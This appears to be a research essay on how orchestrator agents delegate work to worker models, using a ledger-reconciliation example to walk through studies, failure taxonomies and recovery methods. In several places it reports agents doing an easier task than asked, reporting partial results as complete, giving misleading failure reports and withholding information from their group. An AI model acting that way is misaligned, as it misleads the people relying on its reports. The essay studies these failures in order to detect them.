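Splitting a job gains nothing without checks, so the delegator should divide it where checks are possible. Tomašev and colleagues propose *contract-first decomposition*, in which a delegator may assign a task only if it can verify the result precisely. If the result is too subjective, expensive or complex to verify, the delegator keeps splitting the task until each piece can be verified by an available method, such as an automated test or a formal proof.

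The ledger job has several such pieces. One worker could compare the monthly totals and list the months that differ. Another could list the entries in those months that appear in only one ledger. A program can check the second list by adding up the amounts, which should equal the difference between the ledgers if unmatched entries are the only cause. An explanation of why those entries are missing is harder to verify, so the orchestrator should probably work that out itself.

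Contract-first decomposition doesn't cover a piece like this, which remains hard to verify however finely the delegator splits it. Taken literally, the rule would require the delegator to keep splitting forever or not delegate at all. The whole can also be wrong even when every piece passes its check. For example, two unmatched entries might add up to the discrepancy by coincidence when the real cause is an exchange rate.

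Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a delegator draft several ways of splitting a job, get estimates of success, cost and duration for each from the available delegatees, and keep the alternatives in case circumstances change. Because of the optimizer's curse, the plan with the best estimates will probably be one whose difficulties the delegator has overlooked, so the delegator should discount those estimates just as it would discount a worker's top score.

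### Writing the brief

A worker's chance of success also depends on the instructions it receives. Anthropic found that each worker in its research system needed an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear limits to its task. At first, Anthropic let the orchestrator write short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One worker then investigated the 2021 car-chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains.

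For the first piece of the ledger job, the objective might be to find every month in which the two totals differ. The output would be a table with the month, both totals and the difference. The sources would be the two exported files, with their locations. The limits would be that the worker must not edit either ledger or try to explain the differences. For longer jobs, Tomašev and colleagues would add the worker's role, the resources it may use, how often it must report progress, and the certificates it needs to prove its ability.

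The brief should also include the right amount of background. Ruan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AORCHESTRA*, built a system whose orchestrator can't do any of the work itself. It creates a worker for each subtask by specifying the worker's instructions, context, tools and model. In a separate test of context on 50 of GAIA's research questions, they reported 96% accuracy when the orchestrator selected the relevant context, 86% when the worker got only the instructions, and 84% when the worker got the orchestrator's entire history.

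The true gap may be smaller, because the results for each difficulty level add up to 46 correct answers out of 50 (92%) with selected context and 42 (84%) with either alternative. A difference of four tasks could easily be chance. Still, too much context could plausibly do as much harm as too little, since irrelevant history may distract the worker.

A fuller brief takes the orchestrator more work, which the cost rule can include. Suppose 3 extra units spent on the ledger brief would raise the worker's chance of success from 25% to 70%. Delegating would then take 13.8 units in total, fewer than keeping the job. If the better brief raised the chance only to 60%, delegating would take 16.7 units, and the orchestrator should do the work itself. If the worker needs nearly the whole solution explained, there is little left to delegate.

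### Misjudging oneself

The cost rule needs an estimate of the delegator's own ability as well as the worker's. Suppose the orchestrator puts its chance of getting the ledgers right at 89%, but the true figure is 60%. Doing the job itself, or redoing it after a failed check, then costs 10 + 0.4 × 50, or 30 units. The worker now needs only a 26% chance of success to be worth using, instead of 54%. An overconfident orchestrator would therefore keep jobs it should delegate, even if it estimated the worker's ability correctly.

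People seem to make this mistake. In *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration*, Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2022) gave people and an AI system classification tasks. The AI was better on average, but the two together beat the AI alone only when the AI decided which cases to pass to a person. When people decided which cases to pass to the AI, the combination did no better than the AI by itself.

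In the 2019 working paper *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration*, Fügener and colleagues attribute the poor results to a lack of *metaknowledge*, meaning that people couldn't correctly assess their own abilities. They report that distrust of algorithms doesn't account for the results, and that participants tried diligently to follow a delegation strategy they had been given. They regard the lack of metaknowledge as unconscious, which would make it harder to correct than a reluctance to use AI.

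The people were delegating to a stronger agent, whereas the AI improved its results by delegating some cases to a weaker one, even to people who performed poorly. A weaker delegatee can therefore be useful if it succeeds on cases where the delegator would fail. To benefit from this, an orchestrator has to recognise the cases it is likely to get wrong. The language models in the exam-question study were poor at that, so the AI's success with classification doesn't show that a language model would delegate equally well.

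### Fixed rules and prompted judgement

Few orchestrators calculate costs explicitly. Developers may instead give them fixed rules, ask them to use their judgement, or train them on the results of past decisions.

The agents in Anthropic's research system were bad at judging how much work a question needed, and early versions started as many as 50 workers for simple queries. Anthropic therefore wrote fixed rules into the prompt: one agent with 3 to 10 tool calls for simple fact-finding, two to four workers with 10 to 15 calls each for comparisons, and more than 10 workers for complex research.

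Rules like these are easy to inspect, and they prevent gross waste. But the orchestrator still has to decide how to categorise each question, and a rule about the number of workers doesn't help it judge whether those workers are good enough. Willison reported that by mid-2026 the Claude Code team was advising users to rely on the strongest models' judgement instead. Newer models may need fewer rules, but nobody has published a comparison of fixed rules and model judgement on the same jobs.

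SwarmBench tests the judgement of a prompted orchestrator. It has 400 problems of eight kinds, including downloading the right versions of files, reviewing papers from several perspectives and finding the cause of a software failure. The orchestrator sees only part of each problem and can't answer it or use tools itself. It chooses workers from six smaller models, using descriptions based on public information.

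Better orchestrators got much more out of the same workers. GPT-5.4 averaged 50.5 points across the eight kinds of problem, Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 43.5 and the small Qwen3-30B averaged 25.2. The best of the six workers, GPT-5-mini, averaged 24.4 working alone. The experiment didn't include GPT-5.4 working alone, so it can't show whether a strong model should delegate this work or do it itself. It also doesn't test whether orchestrators recognise jobs that are too hard for their workers, because the orchestrators had to delegate.

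The software-failure problems most resemble the ledger job, since they require finding a cause in logs and other records. GPT-5.4 scored only 10% on them, and no other orchestrator did better. The best worker scored about 3% alone. Even a good orchestrator couldn't get reliable answers from these workers on that kind of problem.

Gao, Jin and colleagues then gave GPT-5.4 notes drawn from earlier runs: general workflows, practical tips and profiles of how each worker had performed. Scores rose by an average of 4 points across the four kinds of problem they tested. Removing the worker profiles lowered scores by 2.5 points, more than removing the workflows (1.2) or the tips (1.8). This is some evidence that knowing the workers improves results, an effect DecisionBench did not find. However, each kind of problem has only 50 examples, so differences this small could be noise, and the notes came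 from runs on the same benchmark.

GPT-5.4's notes also helped other orchestrators. When four other models each used them on the four kinds of problem, 14 of the 16 results improved. A strong orchestrator's experience may therefore help a weaker one that uses the same workers.

In AOrchestra, Ruan and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 read records of completed tasks, including their results and costs, and revise the orchestrator's prompt over five rounds. When the orchestrator could choose among several models, accuracy on GAIA rose from 72.1% to 75.2%, and the average cost per task fell from 70 cents to 57. Even with the revised prompt, letting the orchestrator choose was cheaper but less accurate than using Gemini 3 Flash for all the work, which reached 80.0% at 79 cents per task.

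### Trained orchestrators

Training lets an orchestrator learn from the consequences of its choices, as ToolOrchestra's small model did. In *Uno-Orchestra*, Cui, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to direct nine commercial models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. At each turn, the orchestrator either answers or splits the task into parts, choosing a model and a method for each, such as step-by-step reasoning or running code.

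It learned first by imitating 61,201 successful examples from a stronger orchestrator, then by reinforcement learning on 2,976 questions that orchestrator had failed. A right answer earned between 0.9 and 1, depending on its cost, and a wrong one earned at most 0.1, so a low cost could never make up for a mistake.

The untrained model averaged 48.1% on 13 benchmarks. Imitation raised this to 61.3%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 77.0%. The average cost was 10 cents per question. The best competing system, AgentOrchestra, scored about 66% at $1.21 per question. The lead of roughly 16% that Cui and colleagues report is relative, and equals about 11 percentage points. They name direct use of Claude Opus as a baseline but leave it out of the main results, so it is unclear how much accuracy, if any, the system gains over sending every question to its strongest worker.

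During reinforcement learning, the researchers gave the orchestrator only anonymous labels for its workers and reshuffled the labels for each task. When they revealed the workers' names in one version, accuracy rose by less than a point in each subject area, but the cost per question rose from 16 cents to 82, presumably because the orchestrator sent more work to expensive models with familiar names. A delegator that recognises a strong worker's name may pay for ability that the job doesn't need.

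Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *E3-ORCH*, trained an orchestrator of the same size to set an intermediate goal, plan and assign the work for it, and then choose the next goal based on the results. To find out which decisions mattered, they returned to the same point in a task, tried different goals or plans, and compared the outcomes. The orchestrator saw two workers, one cheaper and weaker, under anonymous labels.

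The trained system learned to divide calls between its workers differently depending on the task. During training, the weaker worker's share of calls rose from 59% to 75% on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, and from 62% to 77% on GAIA. It fell from 55% to 32% on ALFWorld, where an agent carries out household tasks in a simulation. Across seven benchmarks, the trained system beat the best competing method by 0.7 to 3.8 points.

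Part of that success came from treating small samples cautiously. If *k* of the *n* attempts that followed a decision succeeded, the reward was the probability that the decision's true success rate was higher than that of an imaginary decision with no successes in *n* attempts. One success in one attempt earns 0.83 and four in four earn 0.996, whereas a plain average would give both a perfect score. When Liu and colleagues used the plain average, performance fell by 1.7 to 3.3 points. Like shrinking scores toward a group average, the formula keeps one lucky result from counting as much as a long record.

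A trained orchestrator can come to depend on the workers it trained with. E3-Orch improved when given a third worker or more detail about each one, but MasRouter, another trained system, lost about 8 to 9 points. How an orchestrator receives information about its workers may determine whether its training still helps when the workers change.

AOrchestra offers a rare comparison of training with prompted judgement, because different orchestrators directed the same worker, Gemini 3 Flash. Qwen3-8B, a small model, scored 57.0% on GAIA before training and 68.5% after imitating 2,000 examples. Gemini 3 Flash scored 80.0% as the orchestrator with no training for the role, so training closed half the gap. Training also led the small model to make 56% more attempts and nearly doubled its cost per task, so part of the gain may have come from the extra attempts.

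Like ToolOrchestra's, the trained orchestrators were small models, and most of their workers were at least as strong as they were. So none of these experiments shows that a strong model can learn where its weaker workers will fail.

Training also requires a reliable way to tell whether each result is right, which the benchmarks provide and the ledger job doesn't. Suppose the orchestrator learned from its own check, which catches 60% of failures. The worker's answers are right 25% of the time, and another 30% are wrong but pass the check. The orchestrator would therefore record a 55% success rate, just above the 54% at which the cost rule favours delegating.

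## What happens when the task is too hard, and how to notice and recover

Even an orchestrator with good estimates will sometimes assign a job its worker can't do. The harm depends on how soon the orchestrator notices and whether it finds out why the worker failed before trying again.

### Signs of a mismatch

A worker that is out of its depth usually still returns something. On the ledger job, the orchestrator might see any of these:

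| Sign | On the ledger job | What it takes to notice |
|---|---|---|
| Open failure | The worker returns an error or reports that it can't find the cause | Almost nothing |
| Budget spent without progress | The worker keeps rereading the same entries | A limit on time or steps |
| Partial result reported as complete | The worker explains half the difference and stops | Adding up the amounts it has explained |
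| Easier task done instead | The worker lists the unmatched entries but not why they are missing | Comparing the result with the brief |
| Plausible wrong result | The worker blames late invoices when the cause is an exchange rate | Possibly as much work as the job itself |

A program can detect an error message or count steps without knowing anything about bookkeeping. Catching a partial result also takes little effort, but only if the delegator specified in the brief what a complete answer must contain. A plausible wrong result is the most dangerous, because it looks like success and the company may act on it.

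How many failures are easy to notice depends on the system as well as the worker. *MASLab* (2025), a shared codebase for multi-agent methods, analyzes one extreme case, in which a system called AgentVerse ran on the fairly small model Qwen-2.5-14B. AgentVerse requires the model to list a set number of agents in an exact format. Format errors made up 57% of its failures on mathematics problems and 53% on a broad knowledge test, but only about a fifth on graduate-level science questions. The other failures were wrong answers. A format error is easy to notice, but it is weak evidence of whether the model could have solved the problem.

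### How one bad assignment spreads

Suppose the migration consists of eight subtasks that must all succeed, and each has a 95% chance. The whole migration then has a 0.95⁸, or 66%, chance of success. If the orchestrator has overestimated one worker, whose real chance is 50%, that falls to 0.95⁷ × 0.5, or 35%. One bad estimate almost halves the chance of success, even though the other seven are right. Raising those seven subtasks to 99% would bring the total only to 47%, whereas giving the weak one to a suitable worker would restore it to 66%.

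The overestimate also makes the failure harder to trace. When this migration fails, there is a 77% chance that the weak subtask failed (0.5/0.65). An orchestrator that still believes each of the eight subtasks had a 95% chance of success would estimate 15%, the same as for every other subtask, and would have no reason to check the weak one first.

If the weak subtask comes early and nobody checks it, later workers build on a wrong result and may all have to start again. They can't be relied on to catch the mistake. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a pipeline of agents that committed to a confident probability without any later stage checking whether the earlier stages' evidence was substantial. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) also warn of conformity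 bias, in which agents reinforce each other's errors instead of evaluating them independently.

*From Spark to Fire* (2026) treats an error in a group of agents like an infection. Early on, the error spreads if

βρ > δ

Here β is how readily an agent picks up an error from another agent it communicates with, δ is the rate at which agents drop errors, and ρ depends on how the agents are connected. For an orchestrator that exchanges messages with nine workers, ρ is √9, or 3. An error would therefore spread in this group even if agents dropped errors twice as readily as they picked them up. In the experiments, errors saturated quickly in groups with a central hub and accumulated more slowly in decentralised ones.

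An orchestrator is such a hub, so a wrong result it accepts can reach every worker. It is also the best place to stop the error, if it checks results before passing them on.

### What goes wrong in failed runs

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, collected 1,642 records of runs by seven multi-agent systems, whose failure rates ranged from 41% to 87%. Six experts read about 150 closely and identified 14 kinds of failure. A language model then labelled the full set, and its labels agreed well with human experts' on a sample.

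The kinds most relevant to a delegator are below, as shares of all the failures found.

| What a delegator would see | Kinds of failure | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Budget spent without progress | Repeating steps (15.7%), not recognising that the task is finished (12.4%) | 28.1% |
| A different task done | Departing from the task's requirements (11.8%), drifting off the task (7.4%) | 19.2% |
| Errors that pass the check | Incorrect checks (9.1%), missing or incomplete checks (8.2%) | 17.3% |
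| Work that stops too early | Premature termination | 6.2% |

The largest group is therefore one of the easiest to notice. Failures that pass a check are harder to notice. ChatDev, a system whose agents play the roles in a software company, produced a chess program that passed its review because the code compiled. The program had bugs when it ran, and nobody had tested it against the rules of chess. When a user asked ChatDev for a word game without a fixed list of words, it wrote one with a fixed list, which is easier to write.

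The labels don't show how many of these failures came from lack of ability. A worker may repeat a step because it can't think of another or because the system has discarded its earlier results. Failures that plainly involve lost information, such as withholding it, ignoring another agent's input or losing the conversation's history, add up to only about 8%. In another 6.8%, an agent guessed instead of asking for clarification, perhaps because the brief was poor or because the agent didn't see the ambiguity.

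The causes of a failure can be hard to separate. In one record, a supervisor agent told a phone agent to log in to an app with an email address, although the app's documentation, which the phone agent had opened, required a phone number. The phone agent tried the email address, failed, and reported only that the login details were wrong. The supervisor's instruction caused the error, and the phone agent's report didn't correct it, but a more capable agent would probably have noticed the requirement and mentioned it.

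Cemri and colleagues argue that many failures come from the design of the system. Without changing the model, they raised ChatDev's success rate by 9.4% with clearer roles and by 15.6% with an added check of the program against its overall purpose. These gains show that some failures weren't due to a lack of ability. But the researchers deliberately looked for failures that better design could reduce, so we can't use their categories to estimate how many failures better design wouldn't prevent. The model also mattered. When they changed only the model in another system, MetaGPT, GPT-4o had 39% fewer of the failures they attribute to system design than Claude 3.7 Sonnet did. Most of the runs used models from 2023 to early 2025, and current models may fail in different proportions.

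### Error amplification and mixed teams

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with four kinds of team across 260 combinations of model, benchmark and team structure. They gave each team about the same total number of tokens as the single agent. On their measure of error amplification, where a single agent scores 1, workers that never communicated scored 17.2 and workers under a central orchestrator scored 4.4.

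The 17-fold figure for uncoordinated workers estimates how much extra work coordination failures cause, not how much more often tasks fail. Kim and colleagues estimate that the number of failed tasks rises by a factor of only about 1.1 to 1.3. The average success rates they report imply that workers that never communicated failed 1.18 times as often as a single agent (37.0% success, against 46.6%), and workers under an orchestrator 1.01 times as often (46.3% success). The extra-work measure had no significant effect on performance once they controlled for other aspects of coordination.

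The averages hide large differences between tasks. Teams with a central orchestrator did 81% better than a single agent on financial analysis, where agents could research separate questions in parallel. They did 50% worse on Minecraft planning tasks, where each step depends on the one before. In one of those tasks, the orchestrator assigned one agent to look up a recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see. All the agents in these comparisons were copies of the same model, so the losses came from splitting the job badly and spreading one budget across several agents.

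In a second experiment, Kim and colleagues varied the workers' ability by testing 13 teams that mixed strong and weak models on a web-research benchmark. The mixed teams with a central orchestrator scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than teams using only the strong model. In all three model families, teams with strong workers did better than teams in which only the orchestrator was strong. A capable orchestrator apparently couldn't make up for weak workers by directing them well.

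This is the clearest sign in the study that lack of ability does harm, but it comes from one benchmark with at most 100 tasks per team. Yet with Anthropic's models, a team with a weak orchestrator and strong workers scored 42%, ten points more than an all-strong team, though the difference could be chance. Because the researchers chose the teams, the experiment also doesn't show that any orchestrator overestimated its workers.

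The study's most robust result is that adding agents brought little or no benefit once a single agent could complete more than about 45% of the tasks. *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026), the later journal version, is named after this finding. An orchestrator that would get the ledgers right 89% of the time is well above that level, so it should expect delegation to save resources at most, not to improve the answer.

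### Failures that never reach the orchestrator

In *Lost in Delegation*, Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026) removed differences in ability by using the same model as orchestrator and worker. They asked for simple facts, such as the release years of five books or the growth rates of four economies. In the single-agent version, the agent could search the web itself. In the delegated versions, only the workers could search, and the orchestrator saw only their final answers.

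An orchestrator that had to delegate was less accurate than the single agent in 21 of 32 combinations of model, type of fact and period, more accurate in 10 and equally accurate in one. An orchestrator that could choose whether to delegate was less accurate than the single agent in 22, more accurate in seven and equally accurate in three. On facts from before the models' training data ended, the single agent and the orchestrator that had to delegate both averaged 77% accuracy. On later facts, the single agent averaged 75% and the orchestrator that had to delegate averaged 66%.

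Bad briefs explain part of the loss. Asked when the 2026 novel *The Night We Met* came out, GPT-5 told its worker to find the release year of a song with that title. The worker answered 2015, which was correct for the song. When GPT-5's briefs for recent books specified whether the item was a book, a film or something else, they named the right type only 4% to 6% of the time. GPT-5 didn't know these books, so it substituted something familiar. A more capable worker would not reliably fix such a brief. In another case, a worker told to find a film came across the right novel three times in its search results and still answered with a guess about the film.

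Another reason delegation did worse is that information got lost. When a website refused access, single agents still answered 73% of the affected questions correctly, compared with 54% under compulsory delegation. A single agent sees the refusal and can try another source. A worker might give a poor answer without mentioning the refusal, and the orchestrator might then send the next worker to the same site.

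Stojanovska and colleagues tried telling workers to report pages they couldn't open. On requests for recent growth rates, this raised GPT-5's accuracy when it had to delegate from 35% to 44%, recovering about a sixth of the 54 points it had lost by delegating. The same instruction lowered the accuracy of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, from 73% to 64%. With only 30 requests per test, either change could be noise. The researchers don't say how much of the remaining loss came from bad briefs and how much from missing information, but none of it came from the worker being a weaker model.

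Delegation wasn't always harmful. Qwen3-30B, which had the lowest accuracy in most tests when working alone, did better in six of the eight tests when delegation was compulsory. All the questions were short and independent of each other, whereas the parts of the ledger job depend on each other, so agents would have to share more information.

### Finding the cause

When a worker fails on the ledgers, the cause may be a vague brief, a missing file, too little ability or bad luck. The orchestrator can find out which by rerunning the job and changing one thing at a time.

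| What changes | If the job succeeds | If it fails again |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The first failure was at least partly chance | The cause is probably stable, so look for it |
| The brief is fuller | The first brief was inadequate; keep the worker and write better briefs | The brief was not the only problem |
| The worker gets the missing tool or context | The circumstances were at fault; the estimate of ability can stand | Access was not the only problem |
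| A stronger agent gets the original brief | The job is possible as described, so the first worker probably lacks the ability | The brief or circumstances are at fault, or the job is too hard for both |
| The same worker gets an easier version | The worker has the basic skill; give it shorter or simpler jobs of this kind | The worker lacks the skill itself or something it needs to use it |

An easier version of the ledger job might have one missing invoice among 50 entries. If the worker finds it there but not among thousands, splitting the job may help. If it can't find it among 50, smaller pieces won't help unless they avoid that kind of search.

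The orchestrator should start with the tests that take the least effort, so it should first check the worker's permissions, which takes a moment. Giving the job to a stronger agent takes much more effort, but if the orchestrator has to do the job itself anyway, its own attempt serves as the test. It should work from the brief it gave the worker, or the result won't show whether that brief was adequate.

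Rerunning a failed job once with a better brief gives only weak evidence of why it failed, and a success is often weaker evidence than a failure. Suppose the rerun has a 90% chance of success if the original brief was the problem, and a 25% chance if the worker lacks the ability. A success then multiplies the odds that the brief was at fault by 0.90/0.25, or 3.6. A failure divides them by 0.75/0.10, or 7.5. Because repeated attempts at one job tend to end the same way, trying a few similar jobs is better than running the same one several times.

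Two of the tests can also mislead in ways that more attempts won't fix. An orchestrator that now knows the answer may hint at it in the fuller brief, for instance by suggesting that the worker look at exchange rates. Success then shows only that the worker can follow a hint. A stronger agent may also succeed by filling in what a vague brief leaves out, so if the worker succeeds with a fuller brief, the orchestrator should conclude that the original brief was the problem.

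*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) points out that several causes may be present at once. A worker with a vague brief and no access to the second ledger will still fail if the orchestrator fixes only one of those problems. If no single change works, the orchestrator can fix all the suspected causes at once. If the job then succeeds, removing the fixes one at a time shows which were necessary.

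A worker may also fail even when it has the ability, a good brief and the right tools. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, a study of eight language models, separated failures of competence from failures of cooperation by automating one side of the agents' communication. Several capable models withheld information even though they were told to maximise the group's revenue and gained nothing by withholding it. OpenAI's o3 reached 17% of the best possible group result, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. Explicit protocols roughly doubled the performance of models that lacked competence, whereas models that withheld information improved when given a small incentive to share it. An orchestrator can use a similar method by giving the worker a complete, hand-checked set of inputs, so that any remaining failure must come from the worker.

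Some researchers are automating the search for the causes of failures. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026) reports that the developers of AgenTracer trained a small model to identify the agent and step responsible. They produced its training examples by replaying failed runs with changes and by deliberately inserting faults into other runs.

### When to retry

Retrying with the same worker and brief makes sense only if chance played a large part in the failure. In METR's data, GPT-5 always succeeded on a third of tasks, always failed on a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeds half the time on the mixed tasks, its first attempt at a random task has a 50% chance of success. After one failure, the task is twice as likely to be one that always fails as a mixed one, so the second attempt has only a 17% chance. After two failures, the third has a 10% chance.

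Retries are wasted whenever the obstacle stays the same. A worker without access to the second ledger will fail every time, and one told to look for a film will keep looking for one. Retries also help little when nobody can check the result. If two attempts at the ledgers give different explanations, the orchestrator learns that at least one is wrong, but not which.

Orchestrators don't seem to choose their retries well. In the study by Stojanovska and colleagues, they immediately delegated the same question again 6.6% of the time for older facts and 8.6% for recent ones. The rates were almost the same when the worker's answer was correct, at 6.4% and 8.8%. Orchestrators were much better at choosing which answers to challenge openly. They disputed about 3% of all answers but at most 0.3% of the correct ones, so most of the answers they disputed were probably wrong. An orchestrator might therefore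 do better to state what it doubts about an answer before it asks for another.

The workers wasted effort in a similar way. Of 5,577 pairs of consecutive web searches about the same item, 9% were the same search in different words. Telling models to avoid this hardly changed their behaviour, so a limit enforced by the software may work better than an instruction.

### Splitting only after a failure

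If the worker has the basic skill but the job is too long for it, the orchestrator can split the job, and it doesn't have to do so in advance. In *ADaPT* (2023), Prasad and colleagues proposed splitting tasks only as needed. A worker first attempts the whole task, and if it reports failure, a planner breaks the task into smaller steps. The worker attempts each step, and the planner splits any step that fails, down to a set depth. Easy parts stay whole, and a stronger worker gets larger pieces without anyone estimating its ability beforehand. Later systems such as Uno-Orchestra and E3-Orch also decide during the work whether to split a task.

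Whether it pays to attempt the whole job first depends on the worker's chance of success, *p*. Let *w* be the cost of the attempt and *s* the total cost of splitting the job, doing the pieces and combining the results. Attempting the whole job first costs *w* + (1 − *p*)*s* on average, and splitting immediately costs *s*. If both routes end in an equally good result, attempting it whole is cheaper when

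*p* > *w*/*s*

If splitting a job takes three times as much work as attempting it whole, the worker should try it whole first only when the chance of success is above one third. The worker should therefore attempt the query whole, with its 90% chance of success, but the orchestrator should split the ledger job at once, because the worker has only a 25% chance of completing it whole. An orchestrator that puts the chance on the ledgers at 80% would waste an attempt three times out of four, but it would then split the job, so the overestimate does less harm than it would without a second plan.

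Splitting a task after a failure works only if someone notices the failure. ADaPT relies on the worker's own report, but such reports are a poor guide to success. A worker that reports half an explanation of the ledgers as complete would never trigger a split. A check that doesn't depend on the worker, such as adding up the explained amounts, is a better trigger.

### Reassigning the job or taking it back

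When the easier version fails too, the orchestrator needs a different worker. A slightly better model from the same family may not be different enough. Reid and colleagues warn that agents built on similar models can share vulnerabilities, so the same ledger entry could mislead both. The orchestrator should also revise the brief before reassigning the job, since a new worker would inherit any wrong assumption in it. It can pass on the first worker's evidence, such as the list of unmatched entries, but perhaps should leave out that worker's explanation, which might lead the new worker to the same mistake.

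Taking the job back is sensible when no available worker is likely to succeed or when checking a worker's answers would take as much work as doing the job. It works only if the orchestrator has the necessary tools and can recognize the limits of its knowledge. Stojanovska and colleagues' orchestrators couldn't search the web, but they answered 21% of the questions from memory when delegation was optional. One answering from memory dated a 2018 novel to 2021, but it gave the correct year when it had to delegate.

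### Masking

Whatever the orchestrator does, the outcome should change its estimate of the worker. This won't happen if it quietly corrects the worker's answer and records the job as a success. Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, calls this *masking*: corrections keep up the quality of the output but hide the evidence of how competent the worker is. If a worker succeeds alone at a rate *r*, and a reviewer catches and corrects a fraction *c* of its failures, the success rate after correction is

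*r* + (1 − *r*)*c*

In Azevedo's example, a worker succeeds 66.7% of the time and the reviewer corrects 70% of its failures. The success rate after correction is 90%, which makes the worker look 1.35 times as competent as it is. If a worker has a 25% chance of success on jobs like the ledgers and the orchestrator corrects 60% of its failures, the success rate after correction is 70%, or 2.8 times the worker's own rate.

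The orchestrator's own record could be even more misleading. Of 100 such jobs, the worker gets 25 right, the orchestrator corrects 45, and nobody notices that the other 30 are wrong. If the orchestrator records every delivered answer as a success, the worker has a perfect record on jobs it usually fails. The orchestrator will keep assigning them, and it may check less carefully because the record shows no failures. With fewer corrections, the output would get worse, but the recorded success rate would stay the same.

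Azevedo proposes keeping two success rates, one for the worker's answers before correction and one for the output after it, and basing delegation decisions only on the first. In the ledger example, this would lower the recorded rate from 100% to 55%, though the lower figure would still count the unnoticed failures as successes.

The record should also include the cause, if the orchestrator has found it. A success that depended on a much more detailed brief, for example, is evidence only about jobs with similar briefs. If the orchestrator had to trace the discrepancy itself, it should record a failure for the worker, even though the company got the right answer.
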